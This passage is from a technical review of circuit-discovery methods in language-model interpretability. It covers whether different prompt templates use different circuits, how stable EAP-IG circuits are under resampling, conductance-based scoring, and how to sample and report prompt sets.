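In a third experiment, Sun split statements about sports into five random parts and compared the soft circuits across parts in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised accuracy and stability. But random parts contain the same kinds of prompts, so the comparison mostly measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, as Sun acknowledges.

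How much circuits overlap across prompts can depend heavily on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components for each prompt and calculated what share of them were in the top 10% for at least half of that task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the median share was 89% when the components were attention heads and MLPs, but only 4% when they were single neurons within the MLPs. The 89% may be partly due to heads and MLPs that circuits for different tasks share.

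Sun accepts that two different soft circuits may carry out the same procedure but still counts them as different, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex and so likely to generalize less well. That is a reasonable way to assess a model, but it doesn't settle whether the two circuits compute different things. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable.

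## Different circuits that compute the same thing

Bayat Makou's team tested whether two circuits differ because the model does something different, as researchers often assume when they compare circuits. The team used a copying task for which a model is unlikely to need more than one mechanism, and a standard search still found different circuits for different kinds of prompt.

### Copying rare and common words

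The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and it should continue with the target. In a shortened version, the correct next word after "river cup stone lamp … river cup stone" is "lamp". The words don't form a sentence, so the model has to find where the repeated words first appeared and copy the word that followed them.

The prompts differ only in how common their words are. The team used Pythia models because their training text is public, so words could be counted exactly. The words are split into four frequency bands, ranging from 1.3 to 4.5 occurrences per million tokens in the rarest band to 54 to 186 in the most common. Each band has 703 lower-case, single-token words, matched for length. A control condition mixes the bands in proportion to how often their words occur in the training text.

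The team found the circuits with ACDC, an older and slower method than EAP. ACDC starts from the whole model and tests one edge at a time, working back from the output. It replaces the edge's activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt, which in this study had other words in place of the five repeated ones. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The team extracted 75 circuits, using three fresh prompt sets for each combination of five models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five conditions.

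The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band, and their circuits kept at least 80% of that accuracy. Pythia-70M did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

The circuits looked specialized. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the four larger models, rare-word circuits were also bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, they contained 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for circuits for the most common words. Rare-word circuits in that model scored 92.1% on common words, while common-word circuits scored only 71.7% on rare words.

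These differences are weaker than they look. The Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032 higher within bands than between them, which is about as much as it varied between repeated searches. Much of the gap in transfer is also due to the difficulty of the rare-word test, since even the rare-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B got only 80% of rare words right.

### Testing the differences

The team called the edges that appeared in all five conditions the universal core. The table gives its size and accuracy. (The last column uses a more lenient way of testing the core, explained below.)

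| Model | Share of a circuit's edges in the core | Accuracy of full circuit | Accuracy of core, edge-level | Accuracy of core, source-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 42% | 30% | 51% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 92% | 62% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 96% | 51% | 99% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 93% | 42% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 88% | 12% | 97% |

In the larger models, the core is a smaller part of each circuit and does worse on its own. To test whether this is because larger models have more specialized circuits, the team added edges from one band's circuit to the core and tested the result on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own band and 73.3 points in the others. The same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain in other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain in the edges'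 own band.

The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but the figures suggest that the team added every edge outside the core. In all five models, the gain from adding them matches the full gap between the core and the complete circuit. The paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. If the team did add every edge outside the core, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, which is good evidence against specialization, but it doesn't isolate the edges that looked specialized.

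Another test kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. They form the shared core mentioned in the paper's abstract, which is much more effective than the universal core.

The team also took the activation at the last token of a prompt from one band and patched it, in the full model, into a prompt from another band with a different target. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the results were almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

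This last result is weaker evidence about mechanism than the team suggests. The swaps worked only in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the last token's activation probably already contains the answer. The swaps show that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words, but it could have computed that answer with different mechanisms.

Edges still had a small advantage in their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The team attributes this to the patching method, because the advantage nearly disappeared when they set the missing activations to zero instead. But zeroing also reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, so the test could not have detected an advantage there. It is a useful check only in Pythia-160M, where the added edges still helped by 12.7 points, both in their own band and in the others.

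Word frequency did affect the model's processing. The team converted each layer's activations into word scores and found that Pythia-1.4B reached its answer about seven layers later for the rarest words than for the most common ones. A model can therefore process two kinds of prompt differently while using the same circuit.

### Two interchangeable edges

The team calls this pattern phantom specialization, where circuits differ in structure but not in function. They attribute it to models often having several routes for the same information, of which ACDC keeps only some.

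Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, and either is enough. ACDC tests A first and deletes any edge whose removal changes the output by less than 0.010. With invented numbers:

| | Rare words | Common words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of removing A | 0.011, so A stays | 0.009, so A goes |
| Effect of then removing B | 0.009, so B goes | 0.500, so B stays |
| Edge in the circuit | A | B |

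The two circuits have neither edge in common, although the model uses both edges for both kinds of word. A difference of 0.002 in the first test determined which edge remained. A transfer test would reveal this, because the circuit with A also works on common words.

The same reasoning may explain why the universal core does so badly. Suppose a model has many such pairs, and chance decides which edge of each pair survives in each of the five conditions. The same edge will survive in all five conditions for only about one pair in 16, so the universal core will contain neither edge of most pairs. But one edge of each pair must survive in at least three conditions, so the edges found in three or more conditions will include one from every pair and should work about as well as a complete circuit.

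The results of repeated searches within a band also fit this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the other prompt sets as on its own. The team acknowledges they haven't shown that the model contains independent routes. To test that, they would have to disable several circuits at once.

The study lacks an example in which the same procedure detects a real difference, which the team calls its most important limitation. They tried to create such an example by putting the target before the five words instead of after them, but Pythia-160M never got this right. They also tried removing the ten words in the middle, but the circuits for the two versions transferred well despite a Jaccard index of only 0.54.

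Copying random words is also an unusually uniform task, and there was little reason to expect a second mechanism for rare words. The study therefore shows that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, but it can't show how often they do when templates or relations change.

### Keeping whole components or single edges

Whether researchers notice missing edges depends on how they test a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected and patches the rest. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. If a search selected 3 of a head's 100 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation would also keep the other 97.

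Scoring at source level makes an incomplete circuit look complete. The universal core lacks edges the task needs, and in Pythia-1.4B it scores 12% at edge level but 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference is 22 points. A full circuit that already scores 88% has much less room to improve.

Bayat Makou's team notes that most circuit studies test whole components. For the IOI circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues replaced or kept a head's entire output at a given position. This is reasonable for claims about which heads matter, but it is a poor basis for claims about particular connections, because two circuits that connect the same heads differently can become identical under this source-level evaluation.

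Edge-level evaluation has the opposite weakness. The universal core fails it badly in Pythia-1.4B even though there is no sign of a second mechanism. A circuit may also fail to transfer at the edge level because the search dropped a backup edge that the new prompts need. This explanation is especially plausible for the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because a fuller circuit can work on both kinds of prompt while a sparser one works only on the kind it was found on.

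### Consistency and specificity

Comparing circuits by their edges can exaggerate the differences between them, while comparing whole components can hide those differences. Li and Subramani measured this problem with two criteria. A circuit is consistent if it contains mostly the same units across prompts for the same task. It is specific if it matters more for its own task than other tasks' circuits do.

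They tested five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on IOI, addition, logical expressions, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. A task's circuit contained the units that recurred in at least half of its prompts' circuits. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy:

specificity gap = loss on a task from disabling its own circuit − average loss on it from disabling the other five tasks' circuits.

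With EAP-IG, the gap was 0.7 percentage points for circuits of attention heads and MLPs, and 29.4 points for circuits of individual MLP neurons. The neuron circuits were therefore much more specific but far less consistent, since few neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

The pattern has exceptions. Disabling the neuron circuit for IOI didn't reduce accuracy on IOI. The heads and MLPs found only in the addition circuit were quite specific to addition, and disabling them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

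In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, including 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which suggests that it does something general rather than solving any of the tasks. Shared components may therefore be ones the model needs for almost everything.

In Gemma-2 2B, circuits made of trained features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, even though researchers design these features to correspond to single concepts.

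The attribution method affected overlap even more than the task did. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the slope in the attribution score with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. Overlap alone is therefore an unreliable measure of whether two circuits reflect the same mechanism.

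### Instructions and examples

Researchers can get better evidence from heads by also comparing what the heads output. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with two very different ways to pose a task. An instruction prompt describes the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while an example prompt only illustrates it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

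The team converted each attention head's output into vocabulary tokens and looked for heads whose output names the task. For capitals, one head in Llama 3.1 8B produces words such as "cities" and "towns" with both kinds of prompt. For questions about who makes a product, the same head produces "companies". Counting shared heads would miss this difference between the two tasks.

A head counts as a lexical task head if one of its top ten tokens is on a list of task words for at least 10% of prompts. Across 17 simple tasks, instruction prompts and example prompts that the model answered correctly shared an average of 73% of these heads. The definition is lenient, and the researchers chose the words on the list, although lists written by other language models gave similar results.

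Patching provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged these heads' activations over prompts of one style, scaled them up and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which don't indicate the task. Activations from instruction prompts and from example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads therefore carry information about the particular task in a form that works for both styles.

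This may also explain why wording affects accuracy. On antonyms, accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts for the same words. Lexical task heads produced stronger outputs on prompts the model got right, and strengthening them corrected some of its wrong answers. Some failures involved competition from another task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model named a country instead of a manufacturer, since North Korea can be read as either. Researchers who kept only correct answers would miss this variation, or might mistake a weaker version of one mechanism for a different one.

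Activating the shared heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the explanation. Yang and colleagues also cite work by Davidson and colleagues, who found that models use mostly different heads for instructions and for examples when producing another kind of task representation, called a function vector. Two prompt styles can therefore share only part of a mechanism.

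### What remains of the template circuits

These results weaken, to different degrees, the claims that different templates use different circuits. The table separates evidence based on overlap or similar scores from evidence based on other tests.

| Claimed difference | Overlap or similar scores | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name order in IOI, GPT-2 small (Franco and colleagues) | Circuits cluster by name order | The same head receives different signals |
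| Wording in IOI, Pythia-160M (Franco and colleagues) | Circuits cluster by wording | A close comparison found mostly the same heads and signals |
| Templates in subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small (Wu and colleagues) | Two groups share almost no edges | An exchange of circuits between two prompts mostly worked in one direction |
| Length of numbers in addition, Gemma-2 2B (Sun) | Edge rankings form about five families | Swapping the numbers changes accuracy |
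| Names or letter labels in IOI, three models (Rai and colleagues) | Prompts form separate clusters | Transfer fails in both directions in all three models |

The Pythia-160M result is the easiest to explain without a second mechanism. Wu and colleagues' claim that IOI templates use different circuits is also weak, because it depends on the overlap between circuits that often reproduced the model's behavior poorly.

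Their finding on agreement is harder to dismiss. In the copying study, even Pythia-1.4B's circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, so noise in that search was far from removing all overlap. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ. Still, the split may be real, though perhaps only because the two groups of templates pose different problems.

The evidence on name order is stronger because it describes the information that reaches a head. ACC++ is also less likely to miss one of two interchangeable routes. ACDC may keep only one of two sufficient edges, but ACC++ removes signals until the head's attention drops, so it has to remove both and include both in the circuit.

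Franco and colleagues also removed some of the signals from the model's activations and found that this often affected performance on IOI, even though it barely changed the activations overall. This supports the claim that the model uses the signals. It doesn't show that prompts with different name orders depend on different signals. Showing that would require removing each signal on both kinds of prompt.

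The transfer failures between names and letter labels have the most direct functional evidence in the table. Their main weaknesses are that the two kinds of prompt differ in wording and that the shortfalls are moderate, so backup edges missing from the circuits could explain some of them.

### Showing that a model uses two mechanisms

To show convincingly that a model uses different mechanisms for two kinds of prompt, researchers need to repeat the circuit search on each kind. If circuits for the same kind overlap as little as circuits for different kinds, the difference between kinds is not evidence of two mechanisms. Merging the circuits from repeated searches on one kind also restores edges that a single search may have dropped by chance.

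The merged circuits should then fail edge-level transfer in both directions, while each works well on its own prompts. Rai and colleagues' circuits for arithmetic and entity binding show what a clear failure looks like, since each was nearly useless on the other's task. Success in either direction wouldn't rule out two mechanisms, because one circuit may contain both.

Researchers also need to intervene in the full model. Disabling the parts specific to one kind of prompt should hurt performance on that kind much more than on the other, and vice versa. If performance doesn't drop, a backup route may have taken over, as it did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads.

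Even selective damage shows only that the model relies on different parts. To show that the parts compute different things, researchers have to describe what each part does and find prompts for which the two descriptions predict different answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this for entity binding with their counterfactual prompts.

The whole procedure should also work on a model known to contain two mechanisms. Researchers could build a small transformer that uses a different program for each of two kinds of prompt, then check that the tests distinguish the two programs. They could also run the tests on a transformer that uses one program with redundant connections, where the correct result would be a single mechanism.

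## How far a circuit changes when its prompts are resampled

To tell whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms, researchers need to know how much a circuit changes when only the sample of prompts changes. Méloux and colleagues measured this for EAP-IG on three common tasks. Circuits found on different resamples of the same prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Their detailed results suggest that this average depends a good deal on which prompts they resampled. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges.

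### From single prompts to a list of edges

An edge's exact effect on one prompt is a fixed number, because patching the same edge on the same pair of prompts always gives the same result. The effect becomes a random variable when the researcher draws the prompt from a population. It then has a mean, *μ*, and a standard deviation, *σ*, across prompts. A study of *n* prompts estimates the mean with

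standard error = *σ* / √*n*.

Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit selected from these means is an estimate too, and that researchers should report how uncertain it is.

They first measured how much each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, using the coefficient of variation, *σ* / |*μ*|. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was about half the size of the mean for exact effects, but larger than the mean for scores from EAP, the fast approximation. EAP therefore adds its own variation to the differences between prompts.

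Variation on this scale needn't spoil an average. With 100 prompts, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so the mean exact effect of a typical edge is known to within about 5%. The trouble comes at the cut-off. Suppose a rule keeps the three highest-scoring of four edges, and two researchers each draw 100 prompts from the same population. With invented numbers:

| Edge | True mean | First sample | Second sample |
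| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.296 | 0.304 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| D | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.201 |

Every estimate is off by at most 0.011, but the first researcher reports A, B and C while the second reports A, B and D. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 2/4, or 0.5.

If the effects of C and D vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 each, D will overtake C in 36% of samples of this size. Reducing that to 5% would take about 2,200 prompts per sample, or about 8,700 if the standard deviation were 0.2, as large as the mean.

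A near-tie at the cut-off can also affect edges whose scores are far from it. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues remove every component that has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, and repeat until no such components remain. Losing one edge can therefore remove a whole chain that depended on it.

### Bootstraps, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B. Their tasks were IOI, greater-than and a very short form of subject–verb agreement, in which the prompts are phrases such as "The worker" and "The workers". They changed the data in three ways:

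- For the bootstrap, they drew 100 samples from the original set with replacement, each as large as the set itself.
- For new datasets, they generated independent sets of prompts for the same task.
- For paraphrases, they replaced the prompts with reworded versions.

They ran EAP-IG on each set and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also recorded circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 for bootstrap resamples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

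This order is surprising. One would expect a circuit to change more when the wording changes than when a researcher redraws prompts from the same set. The averages cover different tasks, however, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The appendices give the figures by task. (They have no results for GPT-2 small on greater-than.)

| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
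| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
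| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The missing task doesn't explain the gap between the bootstrap and paraphrases. The gap is wider on the five combinations that all three methods share, at 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrases.

#### Why the bootstrap looks so harsh

A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and, in a large set, omits about 37% of them, but its averages should vary about as much as those from a fresh dataset. The mean score over a bootstrap sample has a standard error of roughly *σ* / √*n*, the same as the mean over *n* new prompts. If the two methods draw on the same population and use sets of the same size, their results should be similar.

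A likelier explanation is that the prompts differ. For IOI, the team took an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a generator from Wang and colleagues. It apparently resampled the dataset for the bootstrap and used the generator to make new datasets. In Llama, IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 15% with new datasets, a bigger gap than redrawing prompts from a single population should produce. The bootstrap doesn't seem to have caused the high error, since the circuit that the team found on the original IOI dataset without resampling had an error of 65%.

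For greater-than, the errors are similar under both methods but the overlap still differs, so the errors don't help explain the difference. Dataset size may play a role. In a study of image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

The study therefore shows that EAP-IG can be very unstable on some standard datasets, but not that models are less sensitive to wording than to the choice of examples. Later papers have tended to overstate what it found about wording. Both Wu and colleagues and *Certified Circuits* cite it as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits drastically, although paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap of the three. How much wording matters presumably depends on the wordings, since Wu and colleagues found agreement templates whose circuits share almost no edges.

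Méloux and colleagues also report that circuits were more stable in GPT-2 small than in the Llama models, and suggest that circuit discovery may get harder as models grow. The evidence is thin, because GPT-2 small has no greater-than results and its perfect score on agreement comes from a circuit with only one edge. On IOI, its advantage was large under the bootstrap, but with new datasets it scored 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the base Llama model.

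### Changing the settings instead of the prompts

The team distinguishes variance, which comes from the sample of prompts, from robustness to the researcher's choices of method. To test robustness, they kept the prompts fixed and changed one setting at a time. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, with each circuit compared with the one from the standard settings:

| What changed | Edges | Error | Jaccard index |
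| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (EAP-IG, summed scores, counterfactual prompts) | 7 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Plain EAP | 7 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| EAP-IG that blends activations instead of inputs | 117 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Scores from the original and counterfactual prompts only | 448 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Median score instead of the sum | 11 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Mean activation instead of a counterfactual prompt | 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
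| Mean activation at each position | 8 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The index makes some of these circuits look more different than they are. Their sizes imply that the circuit with 448 edges contains all seven of the standard circuit's edges, and the one with 117 contains five of them. The index is close to zero because the larger circuits also contain many other edges.

The circuits' errors are a bigger concern. All seven circuits disagree with the model on more than half of the prompts, because the search stops at the first set of edges that connects the input to the output. Connecting them is a much weaker requirement than reproducing the model's behaviour, and it produces very small circuits, most with 3 to 30 edges. Circuits enlarged until they are faithful may be more stable or less, and these results don't show which.

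The choice of counterfactual can also change a circuit's score without changing the circuit. In the instruction-trained Llama model, two combinations of settings produced the same six edges for IOI. The error was 69% with the rest of the model patched from counterfactual prompts and 82% with it patched from the mean activation at each position.

In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues replaced the counterfactual prompt with noise added to the input numbers. As they increased the noise, errors generally rose and the circuits overlapped less. Beyond a noise level of 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but performed poorly, so a procedure can produce similar circuits each time even when those circuits are poor.

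Varying the data and several settings together in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the search was far from random. But half of those edges appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, and only four appeared in more than 80%. (A caption in the paper gives seven, but its list of the most frequent edges has four.) Three of the four start from an MLP, and the fourth connects head 9.9 to the output.

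### A noisy estimate or no single answer

Méloux and colleagues separate two problems that both make circuits differ between runs. The first is an unstable estimate, where the expected scores over the whole population of prompts would determine one circuit, but the researcher has too few prompts to identify it. The second is what statisticians call non-identifiability, where several different circuits satisfy the researcher's criteria equally well. Earlier work by the same group found incompatible circuits in a single network that each satisfied the usual criteria.

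More prompts help only with the first problem. In the invented example, a researcher with 8,700 prompts would almost always report C. But if the model can produce its answer through either C or D, as with the interchangeable edges that Bayat Makou's team describes, reporting only C would hide that D also works. A circuit that stays the same across samples may be just one of several that work, reported each time because the selection rule favours it.

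Sampling noise should produce many small variations on one circuit, whereas several separate solutions should produce clusters of similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices from both bootstrapped and new datasets seemed to fall into several groups. Méloux and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the search finds a few distinct circuits. The pattern is only suggestive, because circuits this small allow few possible values of the index. A single near-tie between two edges would also produce two groups, one for pairs of circuits that contain the same edge and one for pairs that don't.

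A better test would repeat the search with larger and larger prompt sets. Differences due to sampling should shrink as *n* grows, so the steady improvement in overlap in *Seeing Through Circuits* suggests that noise explains at least part of the instability in image models. If overlap stopped improving well below 1, near-ties or the lack of a unique circuit would be more plausible explanations. Deciding between them would require testing whether the competing circuits work equally well.

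### Is the scoring rule to blame?

Wu and colleagues accept that circuits change under resampling but argue that a better scoring rule reduces the problem. EAP-IG averages the slope over *K* equal steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original, then multiplies the average by the total change in an activation *a*. This is the integrated-gradients (IG) score:

IG score = (*a*_K − *a*₀) × (1/*K*) × Σₖ slopeₖ.

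This gives every step equal weight, even if the activation barely moves in some steps and moves a long way in others. Wu and colleagues use conductance instead, an existing measure that multiplies each slope by the activation's change during that step:

conductance = Σₖ slopeₖ × (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ).

Conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) takes about as much compute as EAP-IG. The two methods give the same scores if the activation changes at a constant rate or the slope never changes.

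#### Putting edges in the right order

They justify the change with a property they call additive order preservation. When the output is a sum of separate branches, one branch should get a larger score than another, ignoring signs, if and only if patching it changes the output more. They prove that conductance always has this property and give an example in which integrated gradients does not.

In the example, an input moves from 0 to 3. The activation in the first branch moves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and it affects the output only while it is moving slowly:

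| Input | Change in activation | Slope | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The branch changes the output by 2/3. This is the sum of the products, so it is also the branch's conductance. Integrated gradients multiplies the total change in the activation, 5/3, by the average slope, 2/3, to get 10/9. This result includes the fast change in the activation in the middle, which had no effect on the output.

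The second branch is a straight line. Its activation changes by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and both methods score it at 1. Integrated gradients therefore ranks the first branch higher (10/9 against 1) although the second matters more (1 against 2/3). (The paper prints the two scores as 10/3 and 3, which omits a factor of 1/3 from both and leaves the order the same.)

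The proof for conductance is that, within one branch, the slope multiplied by a tiny change in the activation equals the resulting tiny change in the output, so adding up these output changes along the way gives the branch's total effect. This holds exactly only for sums of separate branches. A transformer adds its components' outputs together, but later layers combine them in ways that are not simple sums. Wu and colleagues argue that the additive case is a minimum requirement and a useful approximation to other cases.

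The theorem also covers only a single pair of prompts. A rule could order the edges correctly on every pair and still produce unstable averages if the edges' real effects differ greatly between prompts. Experiments are needed to determine whether conductance makes circuits more stable.

#### Four subsamples

Wu and colleagues tested this on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from a pool of about 10,000. They used both methods to find circuits of various sizes on each subsample, then calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs. They treated each template separately, so differences between templates couldn't lower the overlap.

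Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. The paper presents these results only as graphs, so there is no average improvement to compare with the 0.56 from Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a faithfulness test patches many edges at once, which produces combinations of activations that neither scoring method accounts for.

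Both methods used 200 steps, so the comparison is fair in one important respect. It supports the claim that part of the instability comes from the scoring rule. But the indices for each template and circuit size come from only four circuits, and the experiment used different prompts and circuit sizes from those of Méloux and colleagues. Nobody has shown that CEAP would stabilize the Llama circuits for IOI, whose bootstrap index was below 0.4.

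### Keeping only the edges that recur

Another response is to keep the edge scores but change how edges are selected. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* notes that some edges get positive EAP-IG scores on some samples of a task and negative ones on others. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used bootstrapping to find edges with consistent scores. Their circuits were more faithful on several tasks and models, though the team also changed two other parts of the selection procedure.

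*Certified Circuits* guarantees a degree of stability when the prompts change. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the team started with 100 prompts and ran EAP-IG on 1,000 random subsets. Each prompt had a 5% chance of being included in a given subset, so a typical subset had about five prompts. The team accepted an edge if it could be confident that more than 90% of such subsets would select it, rejected an edge if it could be confident that more than 90% would leave it out, and left the rest undecided. A theorem guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to nine of the original prompts would not change the status of any accepted or rejected edge.

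The resulting circuit predicted the right name on all the test prompts and had 58% fewer edges than the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit, which got the same score. The unstable edges were therefore unnecessary for that score. But nine changes to a set of 100 prompts is a small disturbance compared with collecting a new set.

The method also favours edges that matter on most prompts. Suppose an edge matters on only 30 of the 100 prompts and scores zero on the others. About a fifth of the subsets will contain none of those 30 prompts, so the edge can't be selected in 90% of the subsets. If a model uses a second mechanism for a minority of prompts, this procedure may leave that mechanism out of the circuit and make the model look simpler than it is.

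### A minimum index of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively propose a minimum index of 0.8 as a guideline.

Researchers can justify the number of resamples by the standard error it gives. For an edge that the procedure selects half the time, 100 resamples estimate the selection frequency with a standard error of five percentage points. Resampling takes little compute, because a researcher can score each prompt once, save the scores and average different selections of them. *Certified Circuits* reports analysing 1,000 subsets for an image model in 2.4 seconds this way, compared with about 17 minutes without saved scores.

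The threshold is harder to defend. Only one of the eight combinations of task and model in the team's own bootstrap results reaches 0.8, the agreement circuit with a single edge. How strict the threshold is also depends on circuit size. Two circuits of equal size must share at least eight-ninths of their edges to reach 0.8, so circuits with 200 edges can differ in 22 of them and still pass, while circuits with six edges fail if they differ in one. The invented example with edges A to D has an expected index of about 0.77, below the threshold, because of one near-tie.

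Differences in size can lower the Jaccard index even when the circuits agree. If a 60-edge circuit lies entirely within a 100-edge circuit, their index is 0.6. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of training that concentrates a behaviour into a smaller circuit, therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. For IOI circuits from different random seeds, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93. The index was 205 times what random circuits of the same sizes would give. These circuits would fail the guideline even though the smaller ones lie mostly inside the larger ones.

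A circuit can pass a resampling test and still be wrong. The agreement circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.80 with new datasets, yet its prediction differs from the model's on 77% of prompts. A procedure that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would score 1, which is why Wu and colleagues also checked that CEAP's circuits were faithful. A bootstrap only redraws the prompts a study already has, so a high index doesn't show whether the circuit would stay the same on templates the study left out.

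Reporting how often each edge appears across resamples is more informative than reporting one average. *Seeing Through Circuits* divides edges into those that appear in more than 90% of repeated searches, in 50% to 90%, and in fewer than half. A claim about a circuit's most frequent edges may still be sound if the circuit has an index of 0.6 because a few weak edges appear in only some resamples. But if the paper's main claim depends on an edge that appears in only half the resamples, the claim is in doubt even when the circuit as a whole scores above 0.8.

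## How to sample prompts, average effects and report variance

Resampling shows how precisely a study measured its result on the kinds of prompt it used. To learn about other kinds, the researcher has to include them when building the prompt set.

### Building the prompt set

Before running any tests, researchers should write down the target population of prompts that their claim covers, including its relations and templates. A claim about how a model recalls facts covers many relations and wordings, while one about how it completes "The capital of [X] is" covers one of each. Without this list, researchers can keep adding templates until the result looks good.

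They should then draw a similar number of prompts from each relation and template, as far as the data allow. A random sample from a pooled dataset won't do this. The factual relations that Hernandez and colleagues studied contain 9,696 facts, of which 24 are capitals, so a random sample of 1,000 would include only two or three capitals.

Researchers should keep some whole templates and relations out of the circuit search. If they set aside a random fifth of the prompts instead, the test set will contain the same templates as the discovery set and can't reveal a failure on new wordings. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues divided the 43 IOI templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into separate groups for training, validation, public testing and private testing. A circuit found on the training prompts is therefore tested on new templates as well as new names.

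The number of templates also limits which mechanisms a study can find. Suppose a model handles a tenth of all possible templates in an unusual way. A random sample of ten templates has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them, however many names the researcher puts into each template. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 templates.

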